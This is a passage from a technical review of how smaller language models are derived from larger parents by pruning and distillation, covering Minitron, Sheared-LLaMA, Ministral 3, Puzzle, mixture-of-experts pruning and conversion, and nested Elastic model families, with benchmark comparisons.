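The distilled models saw fewer tokens because the teacher has to process the text too, and Muralidharan and colleagues wanted to hold compute equal. They underestimated the teacher's share, judging by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. Each token takes about 25 billion operations for the student and 31 billion for the teacher's forward pass, so 100 billion tokens of distillation use as much compute as about 220 billion tokens of ordinary training. This doesn't explain the poor result of the randomly initialized model,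 which had 400 billion tokens and stayed near chance on MMLU. But the pruned model trained without a teacher got less compute than it should have, so the table probably overstates its disadvantage somewhat.

Xia and colleagues had left out the teacher because running it takes extra compute. They accepted that distillation gives a better student for the same number of steps, but argued that plain retraining gives a better one for the same compute. The HellaSwag scores are compatible with that view, but the MMLU scores are evidence against it.

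The table doesn't include a randomly initialised model trained with a teacher, but Sreenivas and colleagues tested one when they derived their 8.4-billion-parameter model from Mistral NeMo 12B. With the same teacher, a model pruned by importance scores did better than one with random weights or one pruned at random. Distillation also worked better than ordinary training when both started from the same pruned model. The advantage of pruning is large early in training. In experiments by Muralidharan and colleagues, a randomly initialised 8B model had a KL divergence of 2.34 from the parent after 1.8 billion tokens, compared with 0.37 for the width-pruned model.

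A student can score higher on MMLU without knowing more facts. To test its method, KT trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models, one from scratch and one by pruning and distillation. According to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models*, the distilled model scored 42.5 percent on MMLU and the one trained from scratch scored 26.9 percent. On Natural Questions, where a model has to write the answer itself, the distilled model scored 9.4 and the other 9.9. Distillation may partly teach the student how to answer multiple-choice questions, so tests in that format could overstate a derivative's hazardous knowledge.

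### When the parent's training data is missing

Outsiders seldom have the parent's training data, so Sreenivas and colleagues first trained each parent briefly on the new text, a step called teacher correction. They suspect that uncorrected parents teach poorly because token frequencies differ between the two datasets. A teacher's probabilities partly reflect these frequencies, so on unfamiliar text the student copies slightly inaccurate predictions.

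During the correction, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, peaked at one fifth of its original peak. The correction lowered the loss on held-out text by more than 6 percent. It hardly changed the teacher's own abilities. Mistral NeMo 12B went from 69.0 to 70.1 percent on MMLU and from 65.1 to 62.3 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Sreenivas and colleagues also tried correcting the teacher during distillation. They pruned the original model, then continued training the teacher on the new text while distilling it into the pruned student. The student did about as well as with a teacher corrected in advance. This saves waiting time, and probably some compute, because distillation already requires the teacher's forward pass over the text.

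Correcting the teacher took more compute than the distillation that followed. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 4.0 × 10²¹ for the distillation, including the teacher's forward passes. Nvidia's headline figure of 94 billion tokens does not include the correction. One corrected teacher can serve several students, as it could for the width-pruned and depth-pruned versions of Llama, so the correction need not be repeated for each. Sreenivas and colleagues also suggest trying fewer tokens for the correction, or adjusting only a small part of the teacher's weights. The NVIDIA tutorial corrects the teacher for just 30 steps of 128 text sequences to keep the demonstration short.

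For distillation, Sreenivas and colleagues used batches of 1,152 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, so the 94 billion tokens amount to about 10,000 steps. The learning rate peaked at 0.0001 and fell to a tenth of that.

Xia and colleagues had a different problem with substitute data when they retrained on RedPajama, whose seven domains include GitHub code, Wikipedia, books and C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. When they kept the domains' original proportions, the pruned model recovered unevenly, doing well on GitHub and poorly on C4.

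To measure this, they needed to know how well an ordinary model of the same size would do in each domain. They estimated this from the three sizes of Llama 2 that they could test, using the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. All three models had trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, so E + B / D^b is a single unknown. That leaves three unknowns to fit to three data points, with no data left to check the fit. For a hypothetical Llama 2 with 1.3 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 0.746 on GitHub and 2.125 on C4. Xia and colleagues warn that these predictions may be biased.

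With the original proportions, the pruned 1.3B model had a lower loss on GitHub code than predicted for its size, but a much higher loss than predicted on general web text. Xia and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves more knowledge of small, predictable domains than of large, varied ones. This is direct but rough evidence that a derivative can do better than its size predicts in one subject and worse in another.

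Their remedy, dynamic batch loading, gives more of the training data to the domains that lag. During retraining they measured the loss in each domain every 400 steps, on 2 million held-out tokens, and updated its share w of the data:

Δ_i = max( loss_i − reference_i , 0 )

new w_i = w_i · exp(Δ_i) / Σ_j w_j · exp(Δ_j)

Suppose C4 makes up 15 percent of the data and its loss is 0.2 above the reference, while every other domain has reached its target. C4's weight becomes 0.15 × e^0.2, or 0.183, and dividing by the new total of 1.033 gives a share of 17.7 percent. If the gap stays the same, the next update raises the share to about 21 percent. The retraining run was long enough for 128 such updates, so the effects of even small gaps accumulate.

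For the 1.3B model, C4's share of the data grew from 15.0 to 49.2 percent. The share from books also grew, while the share from StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, fell from 2.0 to 1.0 percent. The shares settled after about 30 percent of the run. By the end, the gaps between the model's loss and the reference loss were similar across domains, and the model did better on downstream tests than one retrained with the original proportions. A developer who has only one size of the parent family can use the parent's loss as the reference, though this worked slightly less well, especially for mathematics and code.

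The method needs no teacher, but a developer could combine it with teacher correction. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it can't restore performance in a domain that the retraining data lacks. A developer might conceivably use this limitation by leaving hazardous subjects out of the retraining text, but Xia and colleagues didn't test that, and the GitHub result suggests that some specialised knowledge survives with little retraining on it.

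### Ministral 3's cascade

Mistral owned both the parent model and its training data, so it needed neither remedy. Starting from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1, it made three smaller models, pruning each from the one before.

| | Layers | Hidden dimension | Intermediate dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 16,384 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 34 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26 | 3,072 | 9,216 |

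All three models have 32 attention heads, and the pruning procedure has no step for removing them. Like Minitron, it decides which other parts to remove by running a large batch of sample text through the model, but it scores the parts differently.

A layer's score is the length of its output divided by the length of its input, averaged over tokens:

score(layer) = average of ‖output‖ / ‖input‖

Mistral keeps the layers with the highest ratios. Like Block Importance, the ratio needs only one forward pass. *Ministral 3* describes it as simpler than removing layers and retesting the model, but still a strong guide to how important each layer is.

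To shrink the hidden dimension, Mistral uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. It collects the normalised inputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks, computes a single rotation for the whole network, and keeps only the directions with the most variation. Minitron keeps or deletes each existing channel, whereas Mistral's rotation makes each remaining channel a blend of the old ones, so information spread thinly over many channels is more likely to survive.

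In the feed-forward blocks, Mistral scores each neuron by the average size of the number it passes on:

score(neuron) = average of | SiLU(W₁x) · W₃x |

W₁ and W₃ are the block's two input matrices, x is its input, and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. The score therefore uses both matrices, whereas Minitron's formula uses only one.

The sequence for each size is as follows:

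1. Prune the current model to the next size, starting with Mistral Small 3.1 itself.
2. Distil it on passages of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Take one copy and distil it further on passages of up to 262,144 tokens. This becomes the released base model.
4. Take another copy from the end of step 2 and prune it to the next size down.

Mistral Small 3.1 is the teacher at every size. Each student keeps its parent's 410-million-parameter image encoder unchanged and learns a new connection to it. Mistral goes through its data mix only once across the whole cascade. The 3B model therefore builds on the retraining its ancestors received at 14B and 8B, so its own token count understates the total retraining behind it.

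Mistral then post-trains each base model in one of two ways. For the instruction-following version, it fine-tunes the model on example answers, with the larger Mistral Medium 3 as teacher, and then applies preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of its own answers that a reward model has ranked. For the reasoning version, it fine-tunes the model on worked solutions and applies reinforcement learning before preference optimisation. The smallest model, the 3B, was harder to train because plain fine-tuning on worked solutions made it verbose and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Mistral reduced the problem by distilling from another of its reasoning models, Magistral Small 1.2.

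Two-step pruning also produced a higher score in the Minitron experiments. The 4B model pruned from Minitron 8B scored 42.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 37.8 percent for the one pruned directly from the 15B model. However, the first model started from weights that had already been retrained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning in two steps.

### Choosing a teacher

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Mistral distilled the 14B model from Mistral Small 3.1 and, separately, from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. During pretraining, the student taught by Mistral Small 3.1 consistently scored higher, even though the comparison did not adjust for the extra compute the larger teacher needs. *Ministral 3* calls this a capacity gap, meaning that a student may be too small to imitate a very capable teacher well. During post-training, however, the stronger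 teacher worked better.

The student's origin might also explain the result. The student was cut from Mistral Small 3.1, so its remaining weights already produce similar predictions to that model's, while Medium 3 has no such relation to the student. The experiment can't separate the effect of the teacher's size from the effect of its being related to the student. A test with a randomly initialised student would help to separate them.

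In a different setting, Muralidharan and colleagues pruned Minitron 8B to 4B and distilled it from either Minitron 8B or the original 15B model. The 15B teacher gave better results. If the capacity gap were the only factor, the larger teacher should have done worse, or at least no better. The original parent was the best teacher in both experiments, so it is a reasonable default for anyone repeating the work.

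For Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, KT instead narrowed its 11.5-billion-parameter model to about 5 billion, with the original as teacher, and then narrowed the result to 2.3 billion. In the second round, the 5B model taught first and the 11.5B model afterwards. Over the two rounds, KT kept all 48 layers and cut the hidden dimension from 4,096 to 1,792 and the intermediate dimension from 14,336 to 4,608. KT used an intermediate teacher because a large gap between teacher and student can make distillation unstable, and because a large teacher takes a lot of compute to run. By the usual rule, training the 2.3B student takes about 24 billion operations per token with the 5B teacher and 37 billion with the 11.5B one. The evidence that the intermediate teacher improves quality is weaker, because KT's published test compared a distilled model with one trained from scratch, and the result could have been the same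 without an intermediate teacher.

The teacher's post-training also affects the student. Mistral tried both the base version and post-trained versions of Mistral Small 3.1 as teachers while pretraining the 3B model. A post-trained teacher made the student much better at mathematics and code and slightly better at tasks with images. It made almost no difference on MMLU and TriviaQA, which mainly test knowledge. Developers can therefore improve a small model's reasoning by choosing a post-trained teacher, without noticeably affecting its performance on knowledge tests. Mistral doesn't report whether the student also learns to refuse requests as a post-trained teacher does, which matters for safety.

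Mistral also compared two internal versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers for the fine-tuning stage. The version that had been through preference optimisation was always a substantially better teacher than the one that had only been fine-tuned, and the advantage remained after the student's own preference optimisation. Muralidharan and colleagues report a similar result for the choice of parent. When a model has been trained in two phases, first on web text and then on cleaner data, pruning the final version works better than pruning the version from the end of the first phase.

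### When recovery falls short

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied what retraining fails to restore after layers are removed. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To limit compute, they trained each pruned model on a single GPU, using the unpruned model's answers to about 50,000 or 90,000 prompts, depending on the dataset. They used QLoRA, which stores the model at low precision and trains only small matrices added to it.

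After pruning and retraining on the original model's own answers, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks where it had to write an answer (mathematics, programming and summaries). Multiple-choice scores alone would therefore greatly understate the loss. When the pruned model was retrained on the answers supplied with the dataset instead, it kept only 32 percent of the original score on the written tasks.

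The pruned models' mistakes were often elementary. One calculated 32 × 6 as 364 in the middle of an otherwise sensible solution. Another opened a square bracket in a program and closed it with a round one. Looping and repetition are well-known symptoms of pruning, but they don't explain all the failures. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time, mathematics scores sometimes collapsed while the text remained fluent.

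To test arithmetic separately from writing long answers, researchers asked models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only whether the right digit was the most likely next token. Accuracy averaged 29 percent across three pruned models. Fine-tuning recovered some of the lost accuracy, bringing Llama to about 50 percent, compared with 60 percent before pruning.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried a recovery method meant to be more favourable, training all the weights on solutions to the GSM8K training problems. Llama reached 51.5 percent on the GSM8K test, Qwen 65.2 and Mistral 11.3, against 79.3, 89.4 and 46.1 for the unpruned models. They take this as a sign that generic data and lightweight training don't fully explain the gap. However, with the same rule for choosing layers, Llama scored 60.1 percent after lighter QLoRA training on general prompts, and Mistral also did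 better that way. This weakens their evidence, because training all the weights this way was not close to the best available method, and its results can't show the most that retraining could recover.

The depth-pruned Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B is a more demanding test, because Nvidia had already distilled it on 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the released model with their own method, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K and 15.3 percent on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, which they report as 49 and 34 percent of the parent's scores. On the arithmetic questions, the parent had scored 58 percent and the pruned model 13, and the model remained well below its parent even after distillation and fine-tuning.

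Nvidia's own results look very different. The table combines the GSM8K scores from Shrestha and colleagues with those from Sreenivas and colleagues.

| Model | Further training | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.6 |
| Depth-pruned 4.5B | Distillation | 16.8 |
| Depth-pruned 4.5B | Distillation, then fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues | 23.9 |
| Depth-pruned 4.5B | Distillation, then Nvidia's post-training | 71.1 |
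| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's post-training | 83.8 |

The 49 percent is relative to the score of the parent's base version, in the first row. The model fine-tuned by Shrestha and colleagues kept less than a third of the post-trained parent's score, while Nvidia's post-trained version kept 85 percent.

The difference lies mainly in post-training. Nvidia fine-tuned the model on mathematics and code, then on general instructions, and finished with two rounds of preference optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues made one pass over about 90,000 general prompts with QLoRA. They acknowledge the difference and argue that strong results may need curated data and several stages of training that small laboratories can't afford.

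So the model could regain its ability to solve school mathematics problems after losing half its layers, but recovery was difficult, and distillation on general text wasn't enough. Nvidia's mathematics training may instead have taught the model to handle problems like those in GSM8K without repairing the underlying arithmetic. Running the simple arithmetic questions on Nvidia's post-trained version would help settle this, but Shrestha and colleagues had only the version released before post-training.

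Programming ability recovered less evenly. Nvidia's post-trained version scored 60.3 percent on MBPP, the original form of MBPP+, and the post-trained parent scored 72.8. On HumanEval, another programming test, the scores were 42.7 and 72.6. The width-pruned version scored only 47.0 on HumanEval, so layer removal alone can't explain that shortfall.

A low score soon after distillation is therefore weak evidence that a derivative lacks an ability, since someone with better data may restore it. Lighter pruning is safer for a developer with one GPU. In experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, removing two layers kept roughly 85 to 90 percent of the original performance and made the models 10 to 15 percent faster. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 30 percent faster but hurt reasoning much more.

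## Deriving from larger parents and producing several sizes in one run

Minitron and Sheared-LLaMA give every remaining layer the same shape, although some layers matter much more than others. For parents with 70 billion parameters or more, Nvidia uses a method called Puzzle, which lets the layers differ. One layer might keep its full feed-forward block, the next a much narrower one, and a third might lose its attention block altogether. Large models are expensive to run, so Nvidia starts from speed and memory limits for particular hardware rather than a target number of parameters.

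Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so choosing independently among ten options for each layer would allow 10⁸⁰ different models. Puzzle makes this search manageable by testing each option separately and adding up the results.

### Puzzle: choosing a block for each layer

Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, derive a smaller model in five steps:

1. List the alternatives for each layer. An attention block can share its keys and values among more heads, give way to a simple linear layer, or disappear. A feed-forward block can shrink, for example to 87, 50 or 10 percent of its original width.
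2. Train every alternative separately to reproduce the output of the parent block it would replace.
3. Insert one alternative at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and measure how much the model's output changes. Also measure the alternative's speed and memory use on the target hardware.
4. Run a solver that chooses one alternative for each layer.
5. Assemble the chosen blocks and distil the whole model from the parent.

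The blocks in step 2 can be trained in parallel because none depends on another. Bercovich and colleagues used 1 billion tokens for this step and 45 billion for the final distillation.

Step 4 is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let x_ij be 1 if layer i uses option j and 0 otherwise. Let d_ij be the damage measured in step 3, t_ij the time the block takes and m_ij its memory use. In its simplest form, the problem is:

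minimise Σ_i Σ_j d_ij · x_ij

subject to Σ_i Σ_j t_ij · x_ij ≤ T, Σ_i Σ_j m_ij · x_ij ≤ M, and Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every layer i

T and M are the limits on time and memory, and the last condition requires each layer to use exactly one block. Solvers for such problems can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

A hypothetical parent model has three layers that take 10 milliseconds each. Each layer can either keep the parent's block, which does no damage, or use a faster one. The faster block saves 6 milliseconds in layer 1 with a damage score of 0.30, 4 milliseconds in layer 2 with a score of 0.10, and 3 milliseconds in layer 3 with a score of 0.09.

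| Layers with the cheaper block | Time (ms) | Predicted damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 23 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 21 | 0.39 |
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 17 | 0.49 |

With a limit of 23 milliseconds, the best choice is to replace the blocks in layers 2 and 3. With a limit of 20, it is to replace those in layers 1 and 2 and keep the full block in layer 3. A developer who instead replaced blocks in order of least damage per millisecond saved would start with layer 2, then layer 3, then layer 1, and would have to replace all three to get below 20 milliseconds.

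The predicted damage may be wrong, however, because it assumes that the effects of replacing each layer are additive. If layers 2 and 3 do similar work, each can make up for the loss of the other, and replacing both might cause damage of 0.45 instead of 0.19. Replacing layers 1 and 3 would then be better at 23 milliseconds, but the separate scores don't show this.

Step 2 has a similar weakness. Each block trains on the parent's intermediate states, but in the finished model it receives the output of other replaced blocks. The final distillation has to repair this mismatch.

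Xia and colleagues found that uneven layers made a model slower than an even one of the same size. Puzzle avoids this problem because its solver uses measured times and picks an uneven shape only if the blocks are fast enough on the target hardware.

### What Nvidia's large derivatives kept

Nvidia has applied Puzzle to several large parents, including two of Meta's, one of OpenAI's and one of its own.

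| Derivative | Parameters, parent to derivative | Retraining tokens | Derivative's score against the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super | 70 to 49 billion | 40 billion | 98.4% of the parent's, on average |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 405 to 253 billion | 65 billion with a teacher, 88 billion without | 88.1 against 88.6 (MMLU) |
| gpt-oss-puzzle | 120 to 88 billion | 84 billion | 79.3 against 80.4 (MMLU-Pro) |
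| Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle | 121 to 75 billion | 120 billion, then up to 100 billion on long texts | 82.4 against 83.8 (MMLU-Pro) |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The 98.4 percent retention comes from Bercovich and colleagues, who report the same figure for an earlier 51-billion-parameter derivative of a 70B Llama and 99.5 percent for a derivative of Llama 3.1 405B. The pruning removed only 27 to 38 percent of the parameters, so we can infer little from these results about deeper cuts, such as halving an 8-billion-parameter model.

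Removing attention blocks and narrowing feed-forward blocks gave the largest savings for the two Llama parents, according to *Llama-Nemotron*. Nvidia designed the 49B model to run on a single H100 GPU, where it generates text five times as fast as Llama 3.3 70B when serving 256 requests at once. It is still at least 2.17 times as fast when the 70B model runs in its best configuration, spread over four GPUs.

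The model derived from the 405B parent needed a further step, which Nvidia calls FFN Fusion, to reach its final speed. Where Puzzle removes the attention blocks from several neighbouring layers, their feed-forward blocks follow one another directly. Nvidia merged these sequences into fewer, wider blocks whose parts can run in parallel. Puzzle alone had to cut response time by a factor of at least 1.5, and with FFN Fusion the factor reached 1.71.

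After retraining, the 253B model scored 80.4 percent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.6 percent for its parent. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts (here 128,000 tokens), it scored 83.2 against 73.7. These gains probably came from the 88 billion tokens of additional pretraining, for which Nvidia used its own newer data, since pruning can't have produced them. A derivative's scores can therefore reflect both what it inherited and what it learned afterwards, and separating the two requires scores from before the extra training.

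Puzzle is a good choice for a developer with a large parent and fixed hardware. It requires much more work than ranking components once, because the developer has to train, score and time a library of blocks. For a parent of 8 billion parameters, the simpler width pruning described earlier is probably enough.

### Parents with experts

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert might have to process the next token. The number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines most of the computation.

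Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Each of its 48 layers contains 128 experts, and a small network called a router picks 8 of them for each token. An expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 768, or 4.7 million parameters. The experts hold 29 billion parameters in total, but only 1.8 billion of these are used for any one token. The other active parameters are mainly in the attention blocks and token embedding tables.

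A developer can therefore shrink such a model in different ways. Removing experts reduces the total parameter count but not the number of active parameters, as long as the router still picks the same number of experts for each token. Picking fewer experts per token reduces only the active parameters. Making each expert narrower reduces both.

#### Removing experts from gpt-oss-120B

To decide which quarter of gpt-oss-120B's experts to remove, Bercovich and colleagues scored each expert by the error that its absence causes in the output of its layer:

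score(i) = average over x of MSE( f(x), f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) )

Here f is the layer, f⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same layer without expert i, x is the layer's input, and MSE is the mean squared difference. They used about 100 million tokens of the parent's own answers as the sample text because the choice of data strongly affected the scores. They then built versions of every layer with 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 or all 128 experts, and the solver chose among them. It kept far more experts in the early layers than in the later ones.

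Nvidia also changed the attention blocks, which use most of the resources when texts are long. A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the text. Half of gpt-oss-120B's attention layers already cover only the latest 128 tokens. The other 18 are global, meaning that they cover the whole text. Nvidia limited 8 of the global layers to the latest 8,192 tokens, which made the cache 40 percent smaller. For a text of 131,072 tokens, 18 global layers store 2.36 million token positions, while 10 global layers and 8 limited ones store 1.38 million, or 42 percent fewer.

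The usual damage score was poorly suited to choosing these eight layers. It measures changes in the states from which the model predicts the next token, and most tokens depend mainly on nearby text. A layer that retrieves a fact from 50,000 tokens earlier would therefore seem unimportant. Bercovich and colleagues instead tested each change on AA-LCR, a set of questions that require reasoning over long documents.

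Even so, the derivative scored lower than its parent on AA-LCR, at 42.3 against 48.8. It scored higher on RULER, at 59.8 against 50.9, but this doesn't show that pruning left its long-range abilities intact, because Nvidia had also adjusted how the model represents positions in long texts. Bercovich and colleagues acknowledge that a similar change might improve the parent.

Nvidia kept the experts and the router frozen during distillation and the reinforcement learning that followed. The experts that remain in the 88B model are therefore copies of the parent's, and they probably retain any hazardous knowledge stored in them. The model might still have trouble using that knowledge, since other experts are gone and the attention blocks have changed.

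The derivative also writes longer answers, which cancels some of its speed gain. On a node of eight H100s, it generates 1.63 times as many tokens per second as the parent with long texts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort. At medium effort, the derivative's answers are 1.57 times as long as the parent's, so in the same time it completes about 4 percent more requests with long texts and about 22 percent fewer with short ones. At high effort, its answers are only 9 percent longer, and most of the gain remains.

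Reinforcement learning on only high-effort problems improved accuracy but made the answers much longer, while using a mix of all three effort levels blurred the difference between the settings. Nvidia averaged the weights of the two resulting models as a compromise. The final model scored higher than its parent at medium effort (54.9 against 52.9 on average), so some users could switch to a lower setting. Accounting for both accuracy and answer length, Bercovich and colleagues put the gain in completed requests at up to 1.29 times.

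#### Narrowing experts in Nemotron 3 Super

*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* derives a model with 75.3 billion total parameters and 9.3 billion active from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120.7 billion total and 12.8 billion active. The parent has 40 mixture-of-experts blocks, 8 attention blocks and 40 Mamba blocks. A Mamba block summarises the earlier text in a fixed-size state instead of storing keys and values for every token.

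This time Nvidia kept every expert but made each one narrower, and reduced the number of experts used for each token from 22 to an average of 11. The cuts varied widely between layers, with one layer keeping 8.7 percent of its original active expert capacity and another keeping 62.3 percent. Nvidia cut the Mamba states by a quarter in every layer, because the software for running the model couldn't handle sizes that differed between layers.

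To reduce the error from adding up separate damage scores, Nvidia divided the work into three stages:

1. It cut the expert weights to 75 percent of the parent's, shrank the Mamba states and distilled for 24 billion tokens.
2. It cut the expert weights to 60 percent and distilled for 43.2 billion tokens.
3. It halved the average number of active experts and distilled for 52.8 billion tokens.

Nvidia recalculated the scores before each new stage so that they reflected the cuts already made. Across ten tests, this procedure averaged 69.05, compared with 68.48 for making all the cuts at once. Most of this small gain came from AA-LCR and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer with limited time could reasonably make the cuts in one step.

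The finished model serves about twice as many total tokens per second as its parent when each user receives 100 tokens a second. It can also handle eight million-token requests at once on a single H100, while the parent can handle one.

The next table compares both derivatives, after all retraining, with their parents. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult expert questions, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Scores for gpt-oss are at the high reasoning effort setting.

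| Test | gpt-oss-120B | 88B derivative | Nemotron 3 Super | 75B derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.4 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| GPQA | 77.8 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.2 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| IFBench | 64.5 | 67.8 | 73.4 | 71.9 |
| AA-LCR | 48.8 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 56.9 |

Both derivatives lost one to three points on each of the first three tests, which depend heavily on expert knowledge, except that the 88B model lost slightly less on Humanity's Last Exam. The 88B model improved in mathematics and instruction following, skills that its later training could strengthen. Bercovich and colleagues report that its average over all the tests was slightly above the parent's, so the average alone doesn't show that it did worse on all three knowledge-heavy tests.

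The 75B model's scores fell most on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality (from 72.8 to 68.6), and SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software (from 59.5 to 56.9). Nvidia tried to recover the programming losses with reinforcement learning on software tasks, but it had little effect.

### Converting a mixture-of-experts model into a dense one

Even after some experts are removed, the model must keep the rest in memory, so a dense model, which has no experts, may suit a phone or a single small GPU better. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, converted Qwen3-30B-A3B into a dense model of 3.3 billion parameters.

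In every layer, they chose 8 of the 128 experts and joined their matrices side by side to form one ordinary feed-forward block with an intermediate dimension of 6,144 (8 × 768). They copied the attention blocks and token embedding tables unchanged but removed the router, so every token passes through the same eight experts, each with a fixed weight. Distillation from the original model then recovered some of the lost quality.

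The choice of experts mattered most. Earlier methods favour those that the router picks most often, but these tend to be generalists that do similar work. Kim and colleagues instead looked for experts that are important and different from each other. For a set S of experts, they maximised:

log det( K_S + λI ), where K_ij = √(I_i · I_j) · G_ij

I_i is the importance of expert i, based on how confidently the router picks it and how large its output is. G_ij measures how similar the outputs of experts i and j are. I without a subscript is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For two experts with K_11 = K_22 = 1, the determinant is about 1 − K_12². It is 0.19 if their outputs overlap heavily, with K_12 = 0.9, and 0.99 if K_12 = 0.1, so the formula penalises near-duplicates.

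After 0.3 billion tokens of distillation, models built from the most frequently used experts averaged about 37 percent on five tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, while those built from the diverse sets averaged 42 to 43 percent. The diverse sets also tend to keep experts that the router picks rarely but with high confidence. In principle, this could preserve more specialised hazardous knowledge than frequency-based selection, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

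Kim and colleagues then compared the conversion with using the Minitron method to prune Qwen3-32B, a dense parent of similar size, to 3.4 billion parameters. Each student learned from its own parent.

| Model | Distillation tokens | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 billion | 46.1 | 58.1 |
| Pruned from Qwen3-32B in one step | 4 billion | 26.6 | 51.8 |
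| Converted from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.3 billion | 31.7 | 43.4 |
| Pruned from Qwen3-32B in several steps | 0.3 billion | 27.0 | 40.2 |
| Pruned from Qwen3-32B in one step | 0.3 billion | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, as released | | 62.6 | 66.6 |

Conversion was also 1.6 times as fast per training step, because the mixture-of-experts teacher uses 3 billion parameters per token, while the dense teacher uses all 32 billion.

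The lead of 6.3 points at 4 billion tokens probably overstates the advantage. Cutting a dense model by almost 90 percent in one step is unusually harsh. When Kim and colleagues pruned it in several steps, the gap at 0.3 billion tokens shrank from 10.1 points to 3.2, but they didn't test this at 4 billion tokens. They also chose the dense student's shape by its perplexity before distillation. Xu and colleagues found this measure unreliable, and in Kim and colleagues' own experiments, distillation reversed some rankings based on it. A better shape might have narrowed the gap further.

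Neither student performed nearly as well as the released Qwen3-1.7B, which is half their size. More than half of the converted model's free-form answers to MMLU questions were incoherent or stuck in a loop. Kim and colleagues suggest that finding out how good such models can become would take tens of billions of tokens. Fixing eight experts per layer may also permanently remove skills that depended on the other experts.

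The advantage seems to depend on having many experts to choose from. Conversion beat randomly initialised baselines by 13.3 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B but by only 3.7 for gpt-oss-20B, which has 32 experts per layer. The two models also differ in their post-training, so the number of experts may not fully explain the gap. For now, conversion makes most sense for someone who has a strong mixture-of-experts parent, needs a dense model and can't find a suitable small one already released.

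### Several sizes from one training run

A developer who wants three sizes can derive them one after another, as Mistral did in its cascade. Nvidia has also trained several sizes together, with the smaller models nested inside the largest. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) nested models with 9 and 6 billion parameters inside the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano V2, using 110 billion training tokens for the whole family. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a mixture-of-experts parent.

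| Model in the Star Elastic family | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 30 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Medium | 23 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Small | 12 billion | 2.0 billion |

This family took about 160 billion tokens.

To nest the models, Nvidia ranks the channels, heads, neurons and experts by importance, using the kind of activity scores that Minitron uses. Each smaller model uses only the top part of each ranking. If a feed-forward block had ten neurons, the full model might use all ten, the medium model the first seven and the small model the first four. Those four neurons have the same weights in all three models. Some models in a family can also skip whole layers. Once the family is trained, a user can extract any of the sizes without further training, and the single file that contains them all is no larger than the biggest model.

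Small networks decide how wide each part should be for each size. Nvidia calls them routers too, but they choose the shape of the model and have nothing to do with sending tokens to experts. A router receives the target size and gives a probability for each possible width. Training draws a choice at random from these probabilities, and the choices become more definite as training goes on. The objective is:

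L = L_distillation + λ · | C − Ĉ |

C measures the parameters, memory or time that the chosen shape requires, and Ĉ is the target. As in Sheared-LLaMA, training searches for the shape and adjusts the weights at the same time, with a penalty for missing the target. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original parent.

Each training sample went to only one of the three sizes. In the first stage, with passages of about 8,000 tokens, the sizes received equal shares. The second stage used passages of about 49,000 tokens, because the models reason at length before answering and short passages did not prepare the smaller sizes for this. Nvidia gave the largest model more of these long passages than the others, because equal shares improved the smaller models but made the largest worse. The models share their weights, so an adjustment that suits the smallest can harm the largest.

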